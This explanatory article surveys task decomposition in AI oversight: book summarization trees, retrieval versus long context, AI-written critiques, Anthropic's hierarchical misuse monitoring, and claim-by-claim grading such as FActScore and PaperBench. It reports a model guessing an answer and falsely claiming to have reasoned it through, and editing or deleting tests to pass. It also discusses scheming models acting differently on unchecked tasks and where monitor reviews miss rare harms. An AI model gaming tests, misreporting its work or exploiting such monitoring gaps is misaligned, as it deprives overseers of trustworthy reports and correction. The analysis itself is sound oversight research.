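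The lean toward the ending isn't obviously a fault, since the end of a novel usually resolves its plot, but it becomes one when the summary reports an outcome without its cause. A model that reads a mystery in one pass has both the gardener's remark from chapter 2 and the solution from chapter 30 in its context window, while no leaf of OpenAI's tree had the two together. Counting chapters can't show whether the model connects the remark to the solution.

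A model may summarize a famous book well without reading it. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now superseded, each summarized 25 classics, writing five summaries of each book from memory and five from the full text. The two models then compared every summary from memory with every one from the text. For the longest book, *The Count of Monte Cristo* (around 600,000 tokens), the judge in some pairings of writer and judge preferred the summary from memory in nearly all 25 comparisons.

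The researchers suggest that the models lost track of the middle of such a long text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's summary from memory also won for *Hamlet*, which is short. The judging models were also asked only which summary was more complete, and they didn't have the book, so an invented scene would have counted in a summary's favour. The researchers read samples for four of the unusual books and mostly agreed with the models' verdicts, but the result is better evidence of how much these models remembered than of how badly they read.

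### Questions that need only part of a book

A summary has to cover the whole book, but the answer to a question may be on one page. A retrieval program can therefore search the book for relevant passages and give the model only those. As in decomposition, the model works on small pieces, but the question determines which pieces it sees.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with reading the full text on 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. It excluded every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book, which eliminated most of the original 11,584. When a novel fitted in a model's context window, reading it whole beat a single search by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and beat letting the model run up to eight searches of its own by 4.4 points.

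That second gap is small. Eight searches returned at most about 12,000 tokens, from English novels that averaged over 250,000 tokens. Reading the full text helped most with the models that used their context windows best, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 series. With the full text, they all did better than any model did by searching. Most of the 12 models struggled with very long texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier.

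On shorter texts, a model can do as well with well-chosen passages as with the whole text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (Singh and Weems, 2026) describes a system that first searches short recaps of a book's chapters, then searches for passages within the best-matching chapters, and finally adds some of the surrounding text. The recaps resemble the lower summaries in OpenAI's tree, but the system uses them only to choose chapters. The model answers from the original text, so an error in a recap can send it to the wrong chapter but doesn't end up in the answer.

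On 179 questions about 20 articles, a Claude model got 81.0% right with these passages and 79.3% with the full article, a difference of three questions. The passages totaled at most 1,500 tokens, about a quarter of a typical article. Ordinary search, without the first step, scored 70.4%. However, the articles were only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens long and had no chapters, so the program had to divide them artificially.

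The advantage disappeared on novels of over 200,000 tokens. On 1,526 questions about 60 of them, the retrieval system scored 55.7% and ordinary search scored 56.8%. Singh and Weems did not run the full novels through the same model, but they cite scores of 71.8% for an early GPT-4 model and 66.8% for Claude 2.1, which both read the novels whole, on a somewhat different set of books. If models that old did better by reading everything, 1,500 retrieved tokens were probably too few. Less than 1% of a novel is not enough to count reliably how often something happens in it, and the retrieval system answered only 31.5% of such questions correctly.

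### How a current model would do on OpenAI's 2021 test

None of these studies repeats the 2021 ratings, in which people who had read 40 new books scored summaries of them from 1 to 7. With two readers per book and 12 hours per reader, a repeat would take 960 hours of reading before anyone wrote or rated a summary. It would also need different books. The originals came out in 2020, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5.1, so a current model has probably seen reviews and summaries of them, and perhaps the books themselves.

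We can safely infer that a current model would beat the one from 2021, whose average score was well below that of human writers. By 2024, readers found nine in ten of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, and by 2026 GPT 5.4 was covering more of a novel's chapters than Wikipedia's editors did. Neither result can be converted into a score out of 7. A summary can be accurate in every claim and still miss what the book is about, a common complaint from readers of the 2024 summaries. We would therefore still need readers of new books to judge whether current models write better summaries than people do.

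It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from longer windows, because models have improved in other ways too, including at merging summaries. Someone could measure the difference by running OpenAI's tree with a current model, though the published comparisons suggest there is now little reason to build a tree for a single novel.

### Checking a claim against the whole book

A long context window may help a person judge a summary most by letting a second model check each claim against the entire source, not just against lower-level summaries.

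Kim and colleagues tried this on 723 claims about seven of their books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful. The checking model was given no evidence, passages found by search, the quotations the readers had picked, or the whole book. It did best with the whole book. It did worse with the readers' quotations than with the search passages, because a short quotation often makes sense only to someone who knows the surrounding text. Ought's judges had the same problem with quotes from film reviews.

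But the best checker, Claude 3 Opus, had an F1 score of only 47.5 for detecting unfaithful claims. If its misses and false alarms were equal in number, it caught about 33 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected about 36 faithful ones. It had particular trouble with claims about the book's structure or style and claims that depend on common sense, and it mixed up characters. Summarizers make some of the same mistakes, so a checker may accept a false claim because it has misread the book in the same way.

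The order of the material can also affect the verdict. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a checker changed by up to 7.8 percentage points when they only rearranged the documents. Checking a summary against all the documents together was barely more accurate than checking it against each one separately and keeping the best match (64.1% against 63.3%). They recommended separate checks, which are much less sensitive to order. Separate checks work when one document is enough to support a sentence, but they would fail for a claim about how a friendship changes over thirty chapters.

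Omissions are harder to check than false claims. Willison, in *18 posts tagged “long-context”*, describes AbsenceBench (2025), a test that gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed and asks what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average in the results he lists, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on sequences of numbers and 30.9% on changes to code. The model had both versions in its context window, and every omission counted as an error. A summary of a book leaves out nearly all of the text on purpose, so its checker must also decide which omissions matter.

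Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are several generations old, and current models are cheaper to use and probably much better checkers. Kim and colleagues paid $40 per summary for human checks and found that giving a model the whole book for every claim was also expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input for checking 24 claims against an average novel would cost less than $2.

A person can quickly confirm a verdict that rests on a single passage. If the checker rejects the marriage proposal and quotes the lines about the dance, she can read that page in a minute. If it accepts that a mother confronts a thief, she can ask for the scene. But to confirm that something never happens in the book, or that a summary leaves out nothing important, she would have to read the whole book. To find out how often the checker is right about such claims, a developer still has to compare its verdicts with those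 of people who have read the book.

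## Why no published training pipeline uses it

The training descriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their main 2026 models don't mention a human-feedback pipeline built on a tree of subtasks. Either company could still have one, because the descriptions are so short that they would probably omit it.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the model, runs to more than 190 pages. The section on training covers everything after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, in one sentence about "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". A short paragraph adds that Anthropic pays crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. This presumably means choosing between outputs, as OpenAI's labelers did, but Anthropic doesn't give the length of the outputs or mention any help for the workers.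 Anthropic did use recursive summarization on records of the model's training, but only to look for bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two short paragraphs on data and training, which say that the model learns through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers but don't explain where the rewards come from. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", also without details. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company also said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. A supervising model could grade whole outputs, write criticisms for a person to read, or split an output into pieces and judge each one. The system card's two paragraphs don't specify which of these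 the supervising models did.

Other documents add little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists types and amounts of data, such as more than a million hours each of audio and video. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* gives "undisclosed" for the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

The companies disclose almost none of their methods, so their silence about decomposition is only weak evidence that they don't use it. Slightly better evidence comes from Jan Leike, one of the method's inventors and a co-author of the book paper, who later left OpenAI. In his July 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he mentioned in passing that developers use models to train and supervise other models as reward models, in constitutional AI (where a model judges answers by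 a set of written principles) and as monitors after release. He didn't list decomposition among these ordinary tools, and he discussed scalable oversight as a set of experiments, most of them unfinished. A company could have adopted decomposition since then.

### Worse summaries than direct training

The commenter who spoke for the book project in an online discussion said a reason to abandon its method was that it would produce worse summaries than end-to-end fine-tuning, which trains a model to go straight from the whole book to the finished summary.

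In the summary of *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's demonstration, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. The mistake seems to come from two lines in which Romeo tells the poison he must use it at Juliet's grave. Nothing higher in the tree corrected it, whereas a model that reads the whole play also has the scene in which Romeo drinks the poison.

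The commenter thought in retrospect that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. Suppose a character in chapter 2 also appeared in chapter 1, but the summary of chapter 1 leaves him out. A better procedure would generate the question of who he is and send it to a model that had read chapter 1. OpenAI's fixed plan had no place for such a question. Building a procedure that allowed one would have been harder but more informative, because choosing the questions is the part of the method that most needs testing.

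If one model reads both chapters of a novel, though, nobody has to ask the question. The quality problem comes from the reading limit, so here longer context windows are a direct cause of the method's disappearance. When models could read only 2,048 tokens, a tree was the only way to summarize a whole book, despite its faults. Once models could read the whole book, the tree still had those faults but was no longer necessary.

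This explains why developers don't train models to write by splitting the task into a tree of subtasks, but not why they don't have people evaluate the writing that way. Even if a model read the whole book and wrote its summary directly, labelers could still evaluate the summary piece by piece, much as Ought's participants evaluated claims about film reviews.

### A few expensive labels

The obvious alternative is to pay people to judge the long work in full. OpenAI's readers took about 12 hours to read an average book of 120,000 tokens. At that pace, reading a million tokens would take around 100 hours. Ordinary training on human feedback uses tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so having people read everything in full looks hopeless.

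It may not be, if a model needs few long examples. One forum commenter thought it plausible that a model with plenty of feedback on short tasks would learn from feedback on long ones very efficiently, so that a thousand or a few thousand samples might be enough. The estimate runs like this:

```
$2,000,000 / 1,000 samples  = $2,000 per sample
$2,000 / 10 hours           = $200 per hour
```

The estimate implies that an experienced software engineer costs $200 an hour. The whole set would take 10,000 hours of work. Earlier human-feedback projects used thousands of hours, so this would be an increase but not an enormous one. The commenter also considered a more generous version, in which 100 skilled employees each spend five days per label and together finish 1,000 labels in 50 days.

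In ten hours, someone reading at the speed of OpenAI's readers would cover about 100,000 tokens, which is most of one novel but only a tenth of what the largest context windows hold. Reading a full million tokens at $200 an hour would cost $20,000 per sample, or $20 million for a thousand samples. The cost for code could be much lower, because an engineer judging a change to a large program wouldn't read every line.

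Even $20 million is small next to the cost of training. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used to train models, for Astra. If each GPU costs $2 an hour to rent (an assumed round figure), 100,000 cost $200,000 an hour, and $20 million pays for about four days. The labour spent on the book project would have been enough for up to twice as many whole-book summaries as there are samples in the estimate, but OpenAI had no model that could read a whole book and learn from those summaries. So the price of labels probably isn't what keeps developers from collecting judgements of long work, with or without a tree.

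The weak point is the assumption that a thousand samples are enough. The commenter offered it as a guess and wanted more experiments on how well feedback carries over to a new kind of task. One suggestion was to train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of quick judgements, then train a second component on the thousand careful ones to predict the errors in the quick ones.

The book project gives the assumption some support, since feedback on the opening of each book was enough. But judging whether a novel's ending follows from its beginning is a different skill from judging a page and a half.

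Leike described a less encouraging experiment. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. On a range of language tasks, the larger model did better than its teacher, even when it had about 10,000 times as much training compute. But when the task was to predict which output people would prefer, which is what a reward model does, the larger model barely improved on its teacher. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't keep working once models are more capable than the people judging them. The experiment concerned poor labels, not short tasks, and as he pointed out, people aren't small models. Still, it's a reason not to assume that a capable model will work out what its judges would have wanted.

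The cost estimate's author guessed that developers currently depend on this kind of generalization, and would have preferred they didn't. Depending on it could cause serious problems if a model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Such a model could behave well on short tasks, where people check its work, and differently on long ones, so good results on the short tasks would be no evidence about the long ones. In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike similarly worried that a model might understand better than its developers which tasks they can evaluate, and learn that it can do whatever it wants on the others.

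Cost and generalization both concern the judging limit. Longer context windows let a model apply what it learned from short texts to long ones, which makes it possible to rely on generalization but doesn't make that generalization reliable. They also create the judging problem, because hardly anyone has time to check the results of a model that can work on a million tokens.

The estimate's author thought that anyone who spent ten hours on a label would almost certainly use another model to help, which is a simple form of recursive reward modelling. The person would have help without needing a tree of subtasks.

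### Critiques in place of sub-answers

OpenAI's next published work on assisted judging, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), took this simpler route. Its four authors, including Leike and Jeffrey Wu from the book project, present it as a continuation of that project, in which chapter summaries had helped people evaluate a summary of the book. This time, people were given a list of possible mistakes.

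"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" describes models trained on examples to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered a particular topic in a short story, Wikipedia article or other text. Labelers who saw eight critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than a control group that saw none. Other summaries were written by people who deliberately included an important but subtle flaw, and critiques raised the share of labelers who spotted it from 27% to 45%.

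That is a large improvement, but people shown eight critiques still missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The task was also easy, because none of the texts were too long to read and a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. OpenAI named the short evaluation time as an important limitation.

More important for the method's future, the models were better at recognizing flawed answers than at writing critiques that explained the flaws, and this gap didn't appear to shrink in larger models. A critic may therefore detect a problem that it can't or doesn't explain to the person relying on it.

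In 2024 OpenAI moved to code, where even experienced people miss bugs, and trained a model called CriticGPT. Leike described the work as a test of how far one of the simplest methods of scalable oversight could go. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and recorded each one. The team then used human feedback to train CriticGPT to point out flaws. It missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, an improvement Leike put at roughly the equivalent of 30 times more pretraining compute. However, CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of bugs.

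The more important experiment measured whether the critic helped people judge if a program was correct without running it or writing tests. OpenAI compared their answers with the results of tests it already had. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would have a clearer effect.

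An evaluator can use sub-answers, such as chapter summaries, to check every sentence of a book summary, but a mistake that appears in both, such as the false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, will look correct. A critique can point her to the mistake and the page that disproves it.

A bad critique does less harm than a bad chapter summary, at least when the evaluator can check it. A critique directs her to something specific, so she loses only a few minutes if it is wrong, whereas a bad summary can mislead her without her noticing. A critic that has read the whole book can also report omissions that the lower summaries may not reveal.

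Chapter summaries do have the advantage of giving her at least a rough account of every part of the book. Critiques cover only what the critic chose to mention, so if she receives none, she can't tell whether the summary is good or the critic overlooked something.

Critiques are also much easier to build into training, which is probably a large part of their appeal to researchers. Nobody has to decide how to split up the task, and the same kind of critic can work on a summary, a program or a legal argument. Critics have succeeded decomposition in OpenAI's published research and may have done so in its products, but none of the 2026 documents described above shows that labelers for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra had critiques to help them.

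Critiques address the limit on what people can judge. OpenAI's first experiments with them used texts that a person could evaluate in ten minutes, so longer context windows weren't the reason for turning to critiques, and the two developments mostly just happened at the same time. Longer windows later made critics more useful for long work, since a critic can only report that an ending overlooks a clue if it has read both.

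### Work that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a human judge. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run software against a set of tests. The reward costs almost nothing to produce, and about the same whether the model wrote ten lines or ten thousand. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses what share of its training rewards comes from such checks, but mathematics and coding tasks appear in the training records that Anthropic quotes.

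Automatic checking avoids the judging limit instead of solving it, and it doesn't depend on long context. A longer window lets a model reason for longer or work on a larger program, but the tests run the same way.

Checking the result can still reward bad work. In an example Anthropic gives from Claude Opus 5's training, the model was solving a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. It reasoned privately that the answer to this kind of puzzle is usually B, answered B, and told the user it had examined how the diagonals met at the edges, which it hadn't done. If B is correct, a program that checks only the letter will reward both the guess and the false explanation. Anthropic's review also found cases in which the model edited or deleted tests to pass, or tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task.

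Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's work harder for people to judge. In another experiment Leike described, OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school math problems correctly. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The team then also trained the model to convince a small model that was learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones. People's accuracy rose, but the solver ended up much less capable than training on correctness alone could make it. A developer who relies on automatic checks may therefore get more capable models whose work people are less able to follow.

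Many important questions have no such check. Leike's example is whether anybody comes to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Developers want to know this before the agent acts, so letting it act to find out would defeat the purpose.

### The case for recursive oversight

The commenter from the book project generalized this into an argument for the method. Suppose a model proposes a plan too large and complex for anyone to evaluate. If people have no good way to split up the evaluation, the developers have to reward something they can measure about the whole, such as how well things went after somebody carried out the plan. But they wanted to know whether the plan was good before anybody carried it out. A plan that makes the measured result look good and causes harm elsewhere would earn a high reward. The commenter thought that most concrete proposals for overseeing powerful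 models need recursive oversight for this reason.

Leike described the same need by dividing the chain of helpers in recursive reward modelling into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks by themselves, level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level one, and so on. Writing a large program might be a level-two task, because a person can't find all its bugs but can confirm one that an assistant points out. But if proving the bug requires a complicated test, the person may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test, so judging the critique again requires recursive decomposition.

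Whether developers need more than critiques therefore depends on how often a flaw is still too hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. When an audience member suggested stopping at level two, Leike agreed that this would get them very far. Level two would cover all alignment research whose flaws a person could recognize once shown them. He also guessed that companies and governments already work at a mixture of levels and evaluate less well at higher levels.

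A weakness of the levels is that it's hard to know when to trust the assistant. Above level one, the assistant does work that people can't evaluate directly, and Leike considered it an open problem to tell which level a task is on. Some flawed arguments, such as the obfuscated ones that Barnes and Christiano described, may not be on any level, because no critic can point to the flaw.

This is an argument that developers will need recursive oversight, but it provides no evidence that the method works. In OpenAI's book project, extra feedback on the upper levels of the tree didn't improve the final summaries. A company that can still get usable training signals from tests, short comparisons or a critic has little reason to pay for a more complicated method with that record.

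## Where decomposition is used in monitoring and grading

Outside training, Anthropic summarizes recursively to check whether customers are misusing its models. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Some misuse of this ability doesn't show in any single exchange. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

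AI companies usually monitor their models with classifiers, which score each exchange for a known kind of harm. A score for one click can't reveal a click farm, and a classifier may miss kinds of harm it wasn't trained to recognize. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system, adapted from earlier work on recursive summarization, that Anthropic runs alongside its classifiers.

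### Anthropic's two-level tree

At the first level, a model reads one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) and writes a structured summary of what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. An interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred. At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the activity. The report breaks the activity down by type, assesses possible harms, and cites representative interactions so a human reviewer can open the originals.

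The instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns one to the activity it describes. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what people should review. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful activity that no tier describes, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not mentioned. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

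A model summarizing one interaction doesn't have access to the user's other interactions, so it may drop a detail that matters only when combined with details from those, like the gardener's remark in the mystery novel. But the model is given the purpose of the summary, which should help, just as passing a question down the tree helped in the book project.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team checked the first level by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from customers and internal testing, and rating each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the summarizer, 96% of summaries were at least "mostly" accurate, which the team considered good enough for judging harm, and 98% were at least "mostly" complete. At that rate, a report based on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 summaries with major inaccuracies. Those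 inaccuracies may not matter much for a pattern that appears in most of the interactions, but they could for a harm that appears in only two or three.

The reports on users were harder to check because their conclusions are more abstract. If a report concludes that a user's requests together amount to fraud, a reviewer can't confirm it from any single interaction. The team therefore checked reports as part of its ordinary work. A reviewer read the report, and if she agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, she read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They also compared the harm ratings with the reviewers' conclusions and used the results to improve the instructions, but they give no figures for the reports on users.

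This procedure is better at finding false alarms than misses. The reviewer opens the originals only when a report looks suspicious, so if the report on a harmful user looks harmless, the reviewer won't open them unless a classifier flags something. The random sample offers some protection against badly chosen citations. But if six of a user's 300 interactions are harmful, a random sample of ten has only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

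One reason for having two levels was that a model could review only one interaction at a time. Context windows have grown, but a heavy user's interactions can still exceed them. Three hundred interactions of 200,000 tokens each come to 60 million tokens, or sixty million-token windows. Summaries of 300 tokens each would take up less than a tenth of one window. For lighter users, a current model could read everything and write the report in one pass, and might notice connections between interactions that separate summaries lose.

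A larger context window could remove the lower level of the tree for some users, but the reviewer would still need a short report with citations, because she has many users to review and can't read a million tokens for each.

Anthropic has since used the method more widely. *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) lists it as a way to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. Anthropic also used it alongside Clio, a tool that groups conversations from many users to show broad patterns, to investigate misuse, including the operation of many social media bots. By 2026, the company was applying recursive summarization to records of its own models' training, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.

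### Checking a text claim by claim

Developers also use decomposition to measure how often a model's statements are true. A single verdict on a whole biography is not very informative if most of it is right and a few details are wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and count how many of them a trusted source supports:

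```
score of a text = supported facts / all facts
```

A model's score is its average over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues tested biographies against Wikipedia because biographies are mostly verifiable statements. Sentences were too large a unit to grade, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

People checked the biographies at first, at about $4 each. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Min and colleagues then built a program that retrieves passages for each fact and has a language model judge it. The program's estimates of a model's score were off by less than 2%, although an average can be accurate even when some individual verdicts are wrong. It checked 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

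The score measures how much of a text is correct but not how much it leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less or by declining to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, and these refusals didn't lower its score. The score also gives every fact the same weight, whether it concerns a person's middle name or a murder conviction.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes this method in two ways. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE checks each fact with Google searches instead of a fixed source, and its score takes into account how much information people would want. Suppose readers want 40 facts, and a response contains 25, of which 20 are supported. Its precision is 20/25, or 80%, its recall is 20/40, or 50%, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 62%. A model can no longer score well by writing one safe sentence, but SAFE still doesn't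 check whether the supported facts are the important ones.

George and Stuhlmüller's Factored Verification and the FABLES study of book summaries also split text into claims, check each one and count the results. All of these methods have trouble with claims that can't be checked against a single passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found seven that a checker could reject only after reading a whole Wikipedia page. In one, Perplexity wrote that the actress Julia Faye had a role in *Cleopatra*, but her page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her.

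### When splitting lowers accuracy

Splitting a text can also make a checker less accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested three ways of splitting with three checkers of different strength. On short claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's way of splitting raised the accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. (On this measure, guessing scores 50%.)

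Hu and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off:

```
without splitting:  A(whole) × (1 - e)
with splitting:     A(piece) × (1 - E)
```

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a text of that size, and e is the chance that a search for evidence misleads it. E is the chance that splitting the text or any of the searches causes an error, so it grows with the number of pieces. In an invented example, e is 2% and E is 10%. Splitting the text then improves a weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 75% of pieces, raising its overall accuracy from 59% to 68%. A strong checker that is right about 85% of whole texts and 90% of pieces gets worse, falling from 83% to 81%. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E directly.

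For one-sentence texts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Splitting therefore helps with longer texts, but only up to a point.

Some of the errors come from bad splits. One test paragraph concerned the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet whose success would depend on its performance in combat, among other things. FActScore's method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check without knowing what "its" refers to or what the factor affects. Another method left the sentence out. In a separate test on ChatGPT's answers to general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini was 65.3% accurate when it checked the answers whole and 57.9% accurate when they were split with FActScore's method. When GPT-4o looked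 for such faults and revised the splits, accuracy rose to 67.0%, so better splitting recovered the lost accuracy but brought little gain over checking the answers whole.

Splitting claims may not be worth the extra cost when the checker is strong. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. George and Stuhlmüller similarly found that GPT-4 gained much less from separate checks than ChatGPT did.

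The evidence for each piece matters as well. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 399 claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. Its F1 score was 56.4 when it judged each claim whole. The score rose to 62.7 when the model received each subclaim with its own human-selected evidence and the correct verdict on that subclaim. With the same evidence but no verdicts, the score was 54.9, slightly lower than for whole claims.

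In practice, nobody has the correct verdicts on the subclaims in advance. When the model used its own verdicts, it scored 59.6 if each subclaim came with its matched evidence, but only 43.4 if each came with all the evidence for the full claim. So splitting helped only if somebody had already found the right evidence for each subclaim, which is a large part of a fact-checker's work.

A program can also split a claim too little. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted a claim with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them. Splitting too finely can inflate a score. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research in which trivial subclaims easily raised a text's apparent accuracy, and proposes adjusting the splits to suit the checker.

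Judging every piece of a claim correctly may not show whether the whole claim is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. A text can also mislead readers without containing a false statement. If a biography mentions a minister's resignation right after a scandal, readers will assume the scandal caused the resignation, but a checker that sees the two facts separately will find no error.

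### Grading research with a weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses a deeper tree that people design in advance. AI agents try to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt.

OpenAI's engineers wrote a tree of requirements for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. The top requirement is to replicate the whole paper. One branch narrows from the paper's methods to a particular model, then to that model's encoder, and finally to whether the encoder sorts its input into 32 bins. The engineers kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves, an average of about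 416 per tree.

A leaf covers one of three things: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every requirement also has a weight, which reflects how important it is compared with the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A small invented tree might look like this:

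```
Replicate the paper                              0.50
  Method implemented            weight 2         0.75
    Training procedure          weight 3         1
    Data preparation            weight 1         0
  Experiments run               weight 1         0.50
    Main experiment             weight 1         1
    Comparison experiment       weight 1         0
  Results match                 weight 1         0
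    Improvement reproduced      weight 1         0
```

The method scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, and the whole attempt scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.5. Only two of the five leaves passed, but one of them, the training procedure, accounts for three-eighths of the total weight.

The attempt earns half marks without reproducing the paper's main finding. Real scores can be ambiguous in the same way. The best agent in the main test, which used the long-superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall, averaging 35.4% on the leaves about code and 0.7% on those about matching results. A reader who sees only the total could think the agent had replicated a fifth of the findings, but the separate scores show that it wrote plausible code and reproduced almost none of them.

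### How well the automatic judge did

OpenAI used its model o3-mini as the judge. For each leaf, the judge received the paper, the requirement, some of the surrounding requirements and the relevant files. If an attempt was too long for the context window, the judge first ranked the files by relevance and read only the top ones. PaperBench therefore relies on file selection to stay within the context window and uses the tree to simplify each judgement.

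To test the judge, people graded partial replications of five papers by hand. Measured against their grades, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It scored highest when judging whether results matched (0.94) and lowest when judging whether code was correct (0.72). Grading one attempt cost about $66 with o3-mini and $830 with o1, a larger model that scored 0.84. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would cost $1,200.

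Averaging makes the judge's mistakes less damaging than in Ought's argument experiment, where one rejected step meant rejecting the whole argument. But mistakes don't always cancel out. Suppose all leaves have equal weight and the judge is right 83% of the time about both good and bad ones. An attempt that deserves 20% will get about 30%, because the judge wrongly passes 17% of the many leaves that should fail. One that deserves 80% will get about 70%. Such a judge can still rank the agents correctly, but their scores will be too close together.

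Starace and colleagues also tried shallower trees, merging everything below a chosen depth into one longer requirement that the judge scored between 0 and 1. For the one attempt whose results they plot, keeping only the top three levels of splitting gave nearly the same total as the full tree, at a tenth of the cost. They call this preliminary and report that the method did poorly in some other cases. A similar total doesn't show that the judge scored each branch correctly.

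PaperBench predicts that better models will increasingly be able to grade whole branches of a rubric, so the rubric can be divided less finely as judges become more reliable. This fits the evidence from fact-checking, where stronger checkers gained less from splitting. But the 15-minute limit on each leaf was based on what a human expert can check, and a better model doesn't make the expert faster. An expert who has to confirm the model's grade for a whole branch may need the smaller requirements again.

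PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, keeps only the leaves about code. Grading costs about $10 per attempt, but o1's scores on this version were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) nevertheless used a subset of the Code-Dev tasks, again with o3-mini as the judge, to test a new method for helping agents replicate papers.

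### How these systems differ from the 2021 method

OpenAI's book project used its tree to train the model that wrote the summaries. The newer systems use theirs to review or measure work:

| | Book summaries | Anthropic's monitoring | FActScore | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what splits the task | A program, by length | Each interaction is already separate | A model | Engineers and a paper's author |
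| Levels | Usually four | Two | Two | Several, fixed for each paper |
| How the pieces are combined | A model writes a summary | A model writes a report | Average | Weighted average |
| Who judges the pieces | People, with a reward model | A model, then people for flagged users | A model, after tests against people | A model, after tests against people |
| Purpose | Training | Review | Measurement | Measurement |

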